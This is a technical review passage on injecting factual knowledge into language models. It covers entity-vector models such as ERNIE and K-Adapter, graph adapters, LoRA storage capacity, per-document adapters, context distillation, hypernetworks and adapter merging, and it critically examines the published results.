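Fu and colleagues tested whether a trained ERNIE used its entity vectors by replacing the matched vectors with random ones at test time. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of its predictions stayed the same. Nearly 80% of the dataset's examples contain no relation, which makes agreement easier, but the figure is still very high.

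If the facts contributed little, these systems must beat BERT for some other reason. Fu and colleagues suggest that the added vectors act as data augmentation, small disturbances that keep a model from overfitting. On Open Entity, matched facts, random facts and noise all narrowed the gap between ERNIE's training and validation losses. However, the researchers took BERT's scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning it, and ERNIE had additional pretraining in every condition. Either could explain part of the advantage over BERT.

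FewRel is an important exception, which Fu and colleagues report only in an appendix. Matched facts led by 2.25 points there, far more than the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues distrust this result because the task is to identify the relation between two entities, and in TransE subtracting the subject's vector from the object's gives roughly the relation's vector. The input may therefore contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues had removed the relevant facts from the graph before training ERNIE, but TransE can often predict a missing triple from the others. Even if the input did contain the answer, the result shows that ERNIE can use entity vectors when they are relevant enough to the task.

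### A smaller graph

Fu and colleagues believe that a model can't learn to interpret a graph with millions of entities during fine-tuning, so it treats the facts as noise. To test this, they added triples to BERT's input as text. As they increased the number of triples per mention, the advantage of matched facts over random ones generally shrank.

To fix this, they use a much smaller graph of concepts. It combines an entity's name and type from Wikidata with a broader concept from WordNet, which has about 117,000 concepts. For a sentence about Grumpy Cat, the added text is "Grumpy Cat cat animal".

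| Dataset | Published BERT score | Matched concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.47 ± 0.44 | 75.09 ± 0.53 |
| FewRel | 84.89 | 87.34 ± 0.06 | 83.43 ± 0.62 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 66.54 ± 1.36 | 61.04 ± 8.84 |

Only the FewRel difference is convincing, and part of it comes from random concepts lowering the score below BERT's. ERNIE had also benefited from matched facts on FewRel without any pruning. Fu and colleagues tested the concepts with ChatGPT too, but it answered 46 of 50 questions correctly with them and 44 without, a difference too small to mean much. Pruning may help, but these experiments don't show that the size of the graph was the problem.

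The findings also apply only to facts supplied during fine-tuning and use. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that adding knowledge during pretraining has had some success. Their control doesn't test a model like KEPLER, which has no facts to swap after training.

Later work with large language models found more benefit from matched information. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) applied the same control to text retrieved for a model that identifies the values expressed in political writing. Relevant passages raised the model's F1 by 1.3 to 2.4 points over random ones, which gave little or no benefit over no passages. The model had no task-specific training, so it could not have learned to ignore the passages during fine-tuning.

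Graph vectors are also still used to predict missing triples, a task that depends directly on the graph. In *Enhancing Large Language Model for Knowledge Graph Completion via Structure-Aware Alignment-Tuning* (2025), removing the step that aligns each entity's vector with the language model's representations made results notably worse on two datasets. Supplying a group of connected triples worked much better than supplying one, so more facts can help if they are relevant to the question. Of the extra information tried alongside the triples, plain entity names gave the best results.

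## Adapters trained on facts beside a frozen model

ERNIE, KnowBERT and KEPLER risk damaging old facts because they retrain the base model's own weights, which adapters leave frozen. The standard adapter design comes from Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, who used it to teach BERT new tasks, not facts:

Adapter(*h*) = *h* + *W*_up *f*(*W*_down *h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

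*W*_down shrinks the hidden state from *d* numbers to a smaller number *m*, *f* is a non-linear function, and *W*_up expands the result back to *d*. If the weights start near zero, the adapter initially leaves *h* almost unchanged, so the model begins training with its original behaviour. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the adapter initially changed *h* too much.

An adapter's two matrices and two bias vectors contain 2*md* + *m* + *d* parameters. For BERT-base, where *d* = 768, an adapter with *m* = 64 has 99,136 parameters. The original design puts one adapter after attention and another after the feed-forward layer, which adds 198,272 parameters per transformer layer and about 2.4 million in all, or 2% of the model. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, BERT-large averaged 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. Many later systems use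 only the adapter after the feed-forward layer, which performs about as well, according to *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024).

An adapter has the same form as a small feed-forward layer, so an adapter with *m* = 64 adds 64 memory slots. If the limit of 2 bits per parameter also applies to adapters, 2.4 million parameters could hold about 300,000 facts of 16 bits each, but most adapters are trained on each fact too few times to reach that limit.

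### K-Adapter

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *K-ADAPTER*, attached a larger module to RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. The module has three blocks, which read RoBERTa's hidden states at layers 0, 11 and 23. Each block works as follows:

1. It joins RoBERTa's hidden state at that layer to the previous block's output.
2. It projects the result to 768 numbers.
3. It runs two small transformer layers, each with 12 attention heads.
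4. It projects the result back to 1,024 numbers, with a skip connection around the transformer layers.

K-Adapter then concatenates the output of the adapter's last block with RoBERTa's final hidden state and passes the result to a task-specific layer. One adapter has about 42 million parameters, 12% as many as RoBERTa.

K-Adapter's blocks don't feed their output back into RoBERTa, so any recall has to happen in K-Adapter's own six transformer layers. A bottleneck adapter, by contrast, can add a fact to the subject's hidden state for the model's later layers to use.

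K-Adapter uses two adapters trained separately, so neither can overwrite the other. The factual adapter learned from 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences matched to Wikidata triples. For example, given "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" and the two names, it had to choose the correct relation from 430. The linguistic adapter learned dependency parsing from a million examples, predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically.

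RoBERTa stayed frozen only while the adapter learned facts. When the researchers later fine-tuned the system for a task, they fixed the adapters and trained RoBERTa, so its original weights were no longer protected.

The table shows F1 scores on Open Entity, TACRED and FIGER. FIGER tests entity types in finer detail than Open Entity. The "multitask" model is a RoBERTa that learned both training tasks by updating its own weights.

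| Model | Open Entity | FIGER | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 76.23 | 77.83 | 71.25 |
| RoBERTa, multitask | 76.97 | 78.84 | 71.62 |
| With an untrained adapter | 76.17 | 77.90 | not reported |
| With the factual adapter | 77.53 | 80.42 | 71.89 |
| With the linguistic adapter | 76.89 | 79.18 | 71.96 |
| With both adapters | 77.61 | 80.54 | 72.04 |

The untrained adapter is a control for the extra parameters. It scored almost the same as RoBERTa, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gains on the two typing tasks. The untrained adapter's published precision on Open Entity, 74.47, is inconsistent with its F1 and is probably a misprint for 77.47, which would fit exactly.

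However, the control doesn't show that stored facts explain the gains. The factual adapter was also trained on more Wikipedia text and trained extensively to classify names in context. Its training sentences usually state the relation it has to identify, so it could do well by learning to recognize relations in text, without storing any particular fact. TACRED is nearly the same task, yet the linguistic adapter did slightly better on it than the factual one. A stronger control would train an adapter on the same sentences with the names shuffled, much as Fu and colleagues swapped in random facts. The gains also come from a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

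LAMA tests recall more directly. The table shows precision at one, with all models choosing from the same vocabulary. The harder subsets leave out questions that are easy to answer from the names alone.

| LAMA questions | RoBERTa-large | With the factual adapter | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.8 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| Google-RE, harder subset | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| T-REx | 27.1 | 29.1 | 33.9 |
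| T-REx, harder subset | 20.1 | 23.0 | 26.2 |

Wang and colleagues report a gain of 1.2 points on T-REx, but their table shows 2.0. The gain on the harder Google-RE questions is 1.2, so they may have read the wrong row.

A two-point gain is small given that the adapter's training sentences came from T-REx, the same collection as these questions. K-Adapter also had no layer for predicting hidden words, so the researchers trained a new one on another set of Wikipedia text, and part of the gain may come from that layer instead of the adapter. Plain BERT-large still scored higher on every set, which the researchers suggest is because RoBERTa's tokeniser breaks up names.

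In *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) estimated which triples K-Adapter had absorbed. They trained a small network to convert each entity's vector in RoBERTa into its vector in K-Adapter, using the vectors of the entity and its neighbours in the graph. The network weights these vectors with softmax, and they counted a triple as absorbed if the neighbour in it had a weight above 0.1. By this measure, K-Adapter absorbed 10.09% of the triples. The share was 17.25% for "part of", 0.12% for "country" and under 0.01% for dates of birth and death.

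The measure is biased against well-connected entities. Softmax weights add up to 1, so at most nine neighbours can have a weight above 0.1, and an entity such as China has far more than nine. This could largely explain the low figure for "country".

Hou and colleagues retrained K-Adapter on only the 10.09% of sentences that matched triples it had absorbed. Its F1 went from 75.94 to 75.95 on Open Entity and from 76.69 to 76.59 on FIGER. Removing about nine-tenths of the factual training text therefore made almost no difference on the tasks where K-Adapter had seemed to benefit most from facts.

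### Adapters trained on ConceptNet

In *Common Sense or World Knowledge?* (2020), Lauscher, Majewska and colleagues trained bottleneck adapters on ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts. They followed random paths through the graph and turned them into text such as "alcoholism causes stigma. stigma is used in the context of christianity." The adapters learned to fill in hidden words in about 35 million of these sentences while BERT-base stayed frozen.

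This made little difference on GLUE, where BERT averaged 75.1 and the two ConceptNet versions 75.5 and 74.6. The effect was much larger on a hand-made set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives Matthews correlation multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Knowledge needed | BERT | ConceptNet adapter, 50,000 steps | ConceptNet adapter, 100,000 steps |
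|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 10.3 | 21.1 | 25.6 |
| Named entities | 15.1 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| Common sense | 29.0 | 25.6 | 24.4 |

The researchers attribute the pattern to what the graph contains. An item might require the model to judge whether a meeting in Stockholm was a meeting in Sweden, and ConceptNet has the triple (Stockholm, part of, Sweden). The common-sense items often require knowledge of idioms or several steps of reasoning, which no single triple covers.

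That explanation is plausible, but a later account of the training data casts some doubt on it. Wold (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Masked Language Modeling and Adapters for Factual Knowledge Injection*, reused the same selection from ConceptNet and lists only four relations in it: "antonym of", "synonym of", "is a" and "manner of". If that list is right, the adapters were not trained on the Stockholm triple.

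Wold tested recall directly with the ConceptNet questions in LAMA. Adapters trained on the four relations lowered the overall scores of BERT and RoBERTa on the 29,774 questions, most of which concern other relations. The adapters improved scores on the "is a" questions, although only 5.7% of the concepts that the models had to predict were in the training text.

Wold then trained new adapters on the relations that LAMA uses, which raised the overlap to 36%. The correct word appeared up to 6.39% more often in long lists of BERT's top-ranked candidates, but it was the first choice about as often as before. The adapter seems to have learned what kind of word usually completes each relation, but not many of the specific answers. It may also have learned some nonsense from the random paths, because a word's meaning can change along a path. One passage runs from "conception is a synonym of fertilization"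 to "enrichment is a gift".

### Adapters trained on medical graphs

Medical graphs have many more entities, which makes it slow to train an adapter to predict the object of a triple. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture-of-Partitions*, used triples from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection of medical vocabularies that the US National Library of Medicine maintains. Their larger graph had 302,332 entities and 4.1 million triples. They split it into 20 parts, cutting as few triples as possible, and trained one adapter on each part. A further layer combines the adapters' outputs *a*ₖ:

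output = Σ *s*ₖ*a*ₖ

The softmax weights *s*ₖ depend on the text, so adapters trained on facts about tumours can get most of the weight when a question is about tumours. Meng and colleagues trained both the base model and the adapters when fine-tuning for a task.

Vladika, Fichtl and Matthes (2023), in *Diversifying Knowledge Enhancement of Biomedical Language Models*, applied the method to OntoChem, a graph about chemicals, diseases and proteins. The table shows both groups' accuracy results on two sets of medical questions, with the spread over ten runs. Both graphs were cut down to their 20 most common relations.

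| Base model and graph | PubMedQA | BioASQ-7b |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, no graph | 55.84 ± 1.78 | 87.71 ± 4.25 |
| PubMedBERT, UMLS | 62.84 ± 2.71 | 90.64 ± 2.43 |
| PubMedBERT, OntoChem | 56.12 ± 2.91 | 84.36 ± 4.73 |
| BioLinkBERT, no graph | 56.76 ± 3.00 | 91.29 ± 3.18 |
| BioLinkBERT, UMLS | 63.62 ± 5.31 | 91.50 ± 2.25 |
| BioLinkBERT, OntoChem | 63.28 ± 4.46 | 90.57 ± 3.14 |

The first two rows are identical in both papers, including the spread, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm them. The seven-point gains on PubMedQA are large, but OntoChem raised BioLinkBERT's score by 6.5 points and PubMedBERT's by only 0.3, even though the same facts should help two similar models by similar amounts. Meng and colleagues also found that the UMLS adapters lowered the score of a third model, SciBERT, from 57.38 to 54.66.

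These tests are also weak evidence of recall, because both supply a relevant passage with each question. Vladika and colleagues describe a question on whether axitinib prolongs survival in pancreatic cancer, which BioLinkBERT answered correctly only with an adapter. OntoChem has no triple linking axitinib to any cancer, and they suggest that the model inferred the answer from this absence. But the supplied passage stated that the drug gave no survival benefit, so the model may just have read the passage better with the adapter.

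The best evidence that the triples matter comes from a test in which Meng and colleagues deliberately divided the graph badly. Accuracy on both question sets fell significantly as the division became more random. Dividing the graph at random left 250,914 usable training triples, compared with 2.8 million for the careful division, so the adapters also had less training, which could explain part of the fall. Even with the careful division, the adapters went through their triples only once or twice, so they probably memorised only a small share of them.

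Calling these "UMLS adapters" also overstates what they cover. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, reviewed 25 studies that used UMLS, mostly for medical questions, and found that the gains were usually modest. Many of the studies, including both of these groups' work, took their triples from a single vocabulary. The one used here, SNOMED CT, doesn't replace DrugBank or RxNorm, which are needed for drug names and dosages, for example. In 84% of the studies, the researchers didn't say which release of UMLS they used, which makes their scores hard to compare.

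### Graph adapters for generative models

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *InfuserKI*, brought graph adapters to LLaMA-2-7B, a generative model. They first turned each triple into a multiple-choice question and kept the ones that the model got wrong, so that the adapters would learn mainly new facts. They placed the adapters beside the feed-forward layers in the last 30 of the model's 32 layers. The output at each layer is

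FF(*h*) + *r* × *a*

where *a* is the adapter's output and *r* is a gate between 0 and 1. A small network computes *r* from the average hidden state over the whole text. The researchers trained it on known and unknown facts to give values near 0 for the first and near 1 for the second. Since each layer has only one gate for the whole text, it can't treat a known and an unknown fact in the same passage differently.

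With *m* = 10, the adapters add about 2.5 million parameters. The table shows results after training on 2,500 UMLS triples, with LoRA as the main comparison.

| Method | New facts learned | Known facts kept | F1 on new wordings | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 92% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| LoRA on a 4-bit base model | 97% | 88% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| InfuserKI without the gate | 97% | 92% | 0.87 | not reported |
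| InfuserKI | 99% | 99% | 0.88 | 0.58 |

The gate clearly reduced forgetting, though even without it the adapters kept more known facts than LoRA did. These facts were other triples from the same medical graph, so the result doesn't show that the model's general abilities were unharmed. Increasing the training set to 25,000 triples left the PubMedQA score at 0.58. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training mainly brings out medical knowledge the model already has.

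They also found that adapters in layers 3–12 learned the most new facts and those in layers 23–32 the fewest. Adapters in the attention layers did worse than those beside the feed-forward layers. This supports using early and middle feed-forward layers, as the editing experiments suggested.

Two comparisons with retrieval give conflicting results, and neither isolates the effect of storing facts rather than looking them up. On a set of UMLS questions, InfuserKI scored an F1 of 0.66 and LLaMA-2-7B with retrieval over the training facts scored 0.42, but only InfuserKI had been trained on the question format. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026), LLaMA 3-8B with triples retrieved from UMLS beat two BERT models trained on the same graph, but it is also much larger and newer.

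Most graph adapters from 2025 and 2026 translate facts from an outside graph into vectors that a generative model can use, rather than storing the facts. A user can therefore update the graph without retraining the adapter for every fact. The simplest place to put these vectors is the input. *ConceptFormer* (2025) represents an entity and its neighbours with a few vectors placed in the prompt, and *LightPROF* (2025) compresses each chain of triples into a single vector. LightPROF trains only the encoder and the projection that produce its vectors.

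*KoRe* (2026) compresses facts into discrete codes. It encodes part of the graph as a vector *v* with a graph neural network, which combines information from connected entities. It then uses a form of residual quantisation, a technique that approximates a vector as a sum of entries from learned lists:

*v* ≈ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

In the usual version, *c*₁ is the entry closest to *v*, *c*₂ is the entry closest to the remaining error *v* − *c*₁, and so on. KoRe can encode entities absent from its training data, which ERNIE's fixed table of TransE vectors can't do. According to the paper, the few earlier attempts at this kind of discrete encoding used only small language models.

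Other designs feed graph information into the model at several layers. *Graph Machine Learning in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes KG-Adapter, which adds layers where the text and the graph attend to each other. *Beyond Prefixes* (2025) inserts attention layers in which each token's hidden state supplies the query and the graph supplies the keys and values. *SLiNT* (2025) adds graph information at marked tokens in the prompt. These last two methods predict missing triples, and both also train LoRA weights, so the graph vectors alone don't account for changes in the model's answers.

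These systems need the right part of the graph for each question, so they face the linking problem that adapters with stored facts avoid. Zeng and colleagues examined the released data of QA-GNN, an earlier system that reads a medical graph, and found that its linker had identified no entity in 58.8% of the answer options for a set of medical exam questions. They also checked a widely used linker by hand and judged only 46.7% of its links correct.

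Even when given the right fact, a model may answer from what it learned in pretraining. *TokenMem* (2026) tested this by giving frozen models facts that contradicted their training, through an adapter that the models read by attention. Qwen3-4B followed the supplied facts in 69–70% of cases, compared with 20–52% when the facts were in the prompt. The adapter had to be trained with false facts to achieve this, since the figure was near zero after the first phase of training alone. TokenMem was still less accurate on ordinary questions, and its developers hope to narrow this gap by training on more subjects.

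## Low-rank adapters that carry facts or whole documents

Most new facts arrive as ordinary text, not as triples in a graph. To put them into added weights, researchers now mostly use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Its full formula scales the product *BA* before adding it to the frozen matrix *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

If *W* is a *d*_out × *d*_in matrix, then *B* is *d*_out × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*_in. The rank *r* is small and *α* is a fixed scale, so training adjusts only *r*(*d*_in + *d*_out) numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

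Multiplying an input by *BA* takes its dot product with each of the *r* rows of *A*, then adds up the *r* columns of *B* using the results as weights. The rows therefore act as keys and the columns as values, as in a bottleneck adapter, but with no non-linear function between them. Because the adapter is linear, *BA* can be added to *W* once so that the model runs at its original speed, or several adapters for the same matrix can be added together.

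### New facts and the old ones they displace

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) measured how many facts a very small LoRA could add to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and what the model lost as a result. The researchers wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, and asked the model each one ten times with different examples in the prompt. The model always answered 2,732 questions correctly ("highly known"), sometimes answered 3,931 correctly ("maybe known") and never answered the other 14,373 correctly ("unknown").

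They then trained rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, using 1 to 3,000 unknown facts, and asked all the questions again. Some training sets also included highly known facts or paraphrases. The table shows the share of facts that dropped to a lower category, for instance from "highly known" to "maybe known".

| New facts | No known facts added | One known fact per new fact | Ten known facts per new fact |
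|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| 50 | 14.8% | 13.8% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 17.2% | 15.1% | 18.1% |
| 500 | 19.5% | 19.1% | 21.3% |
| 3,000 | 23.5% | 20.2% | 14.9% |

The adapters learned nearly everything, including 98% of the 3,000 facts. The test was easy because it reused the training questions and accepted any response containing the right name.

Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing in known facts, but the table supports this only for small amounts. Adding one known fact per new fact reduced the losses at five of the six sizes, while adding ten reduced them at only two. With 3,000 new facts, adding ten known facts for each gave the best protection, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts in ten training passes. Adding ten known facts or ten paraphrases per new fact also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

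Training on 10 facts did more damage than training on 500. The model trained on 10 facts answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, which looks like overfitting to a tiny training set. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the questions, while most of the adapted models almost never declined.

### Capacity in bits

In the DBpedia experiment, the harm to old knowledge began long before the adapter was full. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied Morris and colleagues' test with random strings to LoRA and found that adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. A rank-1 adapter like the one in the DBpedia experiment has about 1.8 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold more than 1,000 bits for each of the 3,000 facts.

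How much an adapter stored depended heavily on where it was placed. With about 37,000 trainable parameters, adapters stored 3.06 bits per parameter on the feed-forward matrices and 2.03 on attention. On the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B, they stored 2.27 and 0.53. Since the strings were random, the feed-forward advantage doesn't depend on the new material resembling facts already in those layers. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust the scale of the output scores, an adapter on an untrained base model stored slightly more than one on a pretrained model.

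Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, used material closer to facts, namely invented phone numbers and the false statements in CounterFact. At each rank, recall held steady until the amount of material reached a certain point, then fell sharply. Adapters with higher ranks could store more. Adapters in the first half of the model generally did better than those in the second half, which agrees with the editing experiments.

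The two studies disagree on which rank uses its parameters most efficiently. Back and colleagues found that efficiency peaked at about rank 4, while Tan and colleagues found that bits per parameter rose from 2.39 at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. But Back and colleagues tested ranks up to 1,024 on at most 20,000 tokens, so their largest adapters may not have reached capacity, in which case adding parameters would automatically lower the measured efficiency.

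The form of the training text also matters. Back and colleagues trained adapters on the introductions of 15 recent research papers and had GPT-4.1 grade answers to questions about them on a scale from 0 to 10. Adapters for Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.2 when trained on the original text and 5.9 when trained on 40 generated question-answer pairs per paper, which had the advantage of resembling the test. Combining the pairs with summaries, rewrites and the original text raised the score to 6.8.

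### One adapter for each document

Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used LoRA to replace the retrieved text in a prompt. Their system, Parametric RAG, prepares an adapter for every document in advance:

1. The base model rewrites the document and generates three question-answer pairs about it.
2. The training program joins a version of the document, a question and its answer into one sequence *x*.
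3. It trains a rank-2 LoRA on the feed-forward matrices to minimise −Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), the usual next-token loss, over the whole sequence.

For each question, a search engine finds the three most relevant documents. The system adds their adapters together and attaches the sum to the model, which answers without the documents' text in its input.

Su and colleagues calculate that each document's adapter takes 4.72 MB of storage for Llama-3-8B. Their formula counts two matrices per feed-forward layer, but Llama 3 has three, so adapting all of them would take about 7.1 MB. At either size, a million documents would need several terabytes. Poly-PRAG, described in *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025), reduces storage by having many documents share a few adapters.

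Preparing a document takes about as much computation as processing a text 12 times as long. Su and colleagues estimate that this reduces total computation once a service answers more than two questions per document in its collection, assuming it would otherwise put six documents in each prompt. With three documents per question, as in their experiments, the threshold would be four questions per document.

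The table gives Llama-3-8B's F1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The "warm-up" adapters began from weights trained on 600 questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets.

| Source of knowledge | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | PopQA | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the prompt | 33.7 | 22.8 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| Adapters | 39.3 | 35.6 | 24.1 | 45.4 |
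| Adapters with warm-up | 42.0 | 45.0 | 29.5 | 55.9 |
| Adapters and documents | 42.6 | 45.6 | 30.6 | 47.3 |

The adapters scored higher than documents in the prompt on all four benchmarks, but part of the gain may come from shorter answers. F1 penalises extra words, and an adapter trained on short answers gives short answers. The warm-up helped a great deal, although its questions were unrelated to the retrieved documents. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later re-test that checked only whether the right answer appeared in the response. By that measure, Parametric RAG did not consistently beat documents in the prompt.

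The training target also has a weakness. The document is still in the prompt when the model predicts the answer in step 3, so the model can lower its loss by reading the document instead of storing it. Only the loss on the document's own words trains the adapter to store the facts. *FCPRAG* (2026) addresses this by leaving the document out of some training prompts.

Pulici and colleagues measured separately how much adapters help a model read an article and how much they store its facts. They trained a rank-8 adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles, using a similar target, and tested it on held-out questions. With the article in the prompt, the adapter raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's F1 from 0.50 to 0.82. Without the article, it raised recall on fill-in-the-blank sentences by only 0.094. An adapter trained on an unrelated article gave 82% of the gain with the article in the prompt, but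 only 2% of the gain without it. Most of the improvement with the article present therefore came from better reading or from familiarity with the prompt format. The adapters did store some facts, but this test may understate how many they can add, because the base model had probably seen these articles in pretraining.

### Imitating a model that has read the document

Context distillation avoids this weakness by never showing the adapted model the document. The "teacher" is the base model with document *c* and question *x* in its prompt. The "student" is the same model with an adapter *φ* and only the question. Training minimises the divergence between their predictions:

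KL = Σ *p*_θ(*y* | *x*, *c*) log [*p*_θ(*y* | *x*, *c*) / *p*_θ₊φ(*y* | *x*)], summed over the possible answers *y*

If there are two possible answers and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.1, the divergence is 1.76. It falls to zero when their probabilities match. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information than the correct answer alone, because they also include how likely the alternatives are under the teacher.

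*Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (Caccia, Ansell et al., 2025) also trains the student to match the teacher's hidden states, which gives the LoRA weights in every layer a direct error signal. The resulting adapters, called knowledge modules, can be trained on the document itself or on text generated from it, such as summaries.

Back and colleagues compared knowledge modules trained on generated material with an ordinary LoRA and with putting the full document in the prompt. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. NarrativeQA consists of questions about books and film scripts, and answers are scored by their overlap with a reference answer. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test on long texts.

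| Source of knowledge | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 13.1 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge module | 29.1 | 30.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 27.1 | 42.4 |
| Document in the prompt | 33.8 | 70.2 |

On NarrativeQA, the knowledge module gave about three-quarters of the benefit of reading the document, but on QuALITY it gave none. The ordinary LoRA had rank 16 and covered every layer, so it takes up about 84 MB per document at 16 bits per number. A knowledge module of the same shape would be the same size. These results give little reason to prefer distillation to training on generated questions, at least for this model.

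### Generating an adapter in one pass

Distillation is slow because every document needs its own training run. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, instead trained a hypernetwork to produce the adapter directly:

1. The frozen base model reads the document, and the hypernetwork takes the hidden states from each layer.
2. In each layer, *r* learned queries attend to these states and produce *r* vectors.
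3. The hypernetwork converts each vector into one row of *A* and one column of *B*.

Training minimizes the same divergence, averaged over about 3.2 million passages, but updates the hypernetwork's 309 million parameters instead of a single adapter. For Gemma-2-2B, the hypernetwork generates a rank-8 LoRA for one feed-forward matrix in each layer. The LoRA weights take up about 4.8 MB per document of up to 8,000 tokens.

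The table compares Doc-to-LoRA with context distillation on 25 generated questions per document. Each score is a percentage of the base model's score with the document, shortened where necessary, in its prompt.

| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Time | Distillation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 86% | 0.2 s | 75% | 465 s |
| MultiFieldQA | 48% | 0.2 s | 53% | 431 s |
| QASPER | 53% | 0.2 s | 48% | 410 s |

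Doc-to-LoRA reached about 82% on the short passages of SQuAD. The times exclude training the hypernetwork, which is needed only once for each base model.

Charakorn and colleagues also distilled each document using the test question, which raised the three scores to 90%, 104% and 95%. A rank-8 adapter can therefore hold the answer to any one question, but it is difficult to prepare an adapter for questions that aren't known in advance.

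Doc-to-LoRA can also interfere with what the model already knows. When the researchers generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked SQuAD questions without their passages, the adapted model scored 0.096, while the base model with that sentence in its prompt scored 0.201. They suspect that the adapted model treats every question as being about the document, because all of its training questions were. They suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data, or borrowing from sparse memory fine-tuning, which changes only a few entries in a large memory.

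Other hypernetworks differ mainly in how they read the document. DyPRAG uses only the final token's hidden state and learns from existing adapters, so it still requires training those adapters first. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes two alternatives. SHINE appends learned tokens to the document and builds the adapter from their hidden states, while CLIK generates the weights for all layers at once rather than layer by layer.

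### Interference between merged adapters

A question may need facts from several documents, and merging their adapters can weaken all of them. Suppose each document's update to a weight matrix is *S* + *D*ᵢ, where *S* is a habit common to all the adapters, such as answering briefly, and *D*ᵢ carries the document's facts. For *N* documents:

Sum = *NS* + Σ*D*ᵢ

Average = *S* + (1/*N*)Σ*D*ᵢ

Adding the updates from *N* documents' adapters makes the behavior they share *N* times too strong. Averaging them corrects this but leaves each document's facts at 1/*N* of their original strength, mixed with updates from the others. Back and colleagues saw the first problem when they added three adapters and performance collapsed. Dividing the sum by three restored most of the lost performance.

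Pulici and colleagues measured the second problem by merging the adapters for 16 to 32 Wikipedia articles. They used three methods that each give an adapter's own update a weight of about 1/*N*. The table shows how much of the gain from each article's own adapter remained after merging.

| Adapter | Gain with the article in the prompt | Gain without the article |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated article | 82% | 2% |
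| Merged | 87–89% | 12–16% |
| Trained on all the articles together | 99% | 94% |

The merged adapters retained the reading behavior but lost most of the facts. The 12–16% figures are not clearly different from zero, and their confidence intervals extend no higher than 32%. The adapter trained on all 32 articles had the same rank as the others, so the articles did not exceed its capacity. However, it needs retraining whenever the collection changes.

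The scale of a merge is easy to get wrong. Averaging the *B* matrices and the *A* matrices of *N* adapters separately, then multiplying the two averages, gives each original update a weight of only 1/*N*². Pulici and colleagues made this mistake at first and attributed the resulting decline to interference. Back and colleagues define their linear average in the same way, so the scale may partly explain why it did poorly against TIES, a method that discards small or conflicting changes.

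Merging even a few adapters can hurt performance, so scale doesn't explain all of the loss. When Back and colleagues used TIES to merge between one and five adapters, always including the ones that held the answers, performance fell with each added adapter. They also tried using one adapter at a time. On a large set of phone numbers, eight rank-4 adapters beat one rank-32 adapter when the system always picked the right rank-4 adapter. But on the research papers, where a text-similarity search picked the adapter, the result was worse than with a single adapter trained on everything.

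One remedy is to train the shared task behavior separately. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) first trains a LoRA for the task, freezes it, and then trains each document's LoRA on top. Merging several document LoRAs then includes the task LoRA only once.

Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks, uses a hypernetwork to generate an adapter for each, and joins these into one adapter of higher rank, which is equivalent to adding their updates. In a test that hid a four-digit number in filler text, this method retrieved the number almost perfectly with up to 40 chunks, probably because the hypernetwork had been trained on documents split into as many as eight. Retrieving one number is much easier than combining facts, though, and the adapter's rank grows with every chunk.

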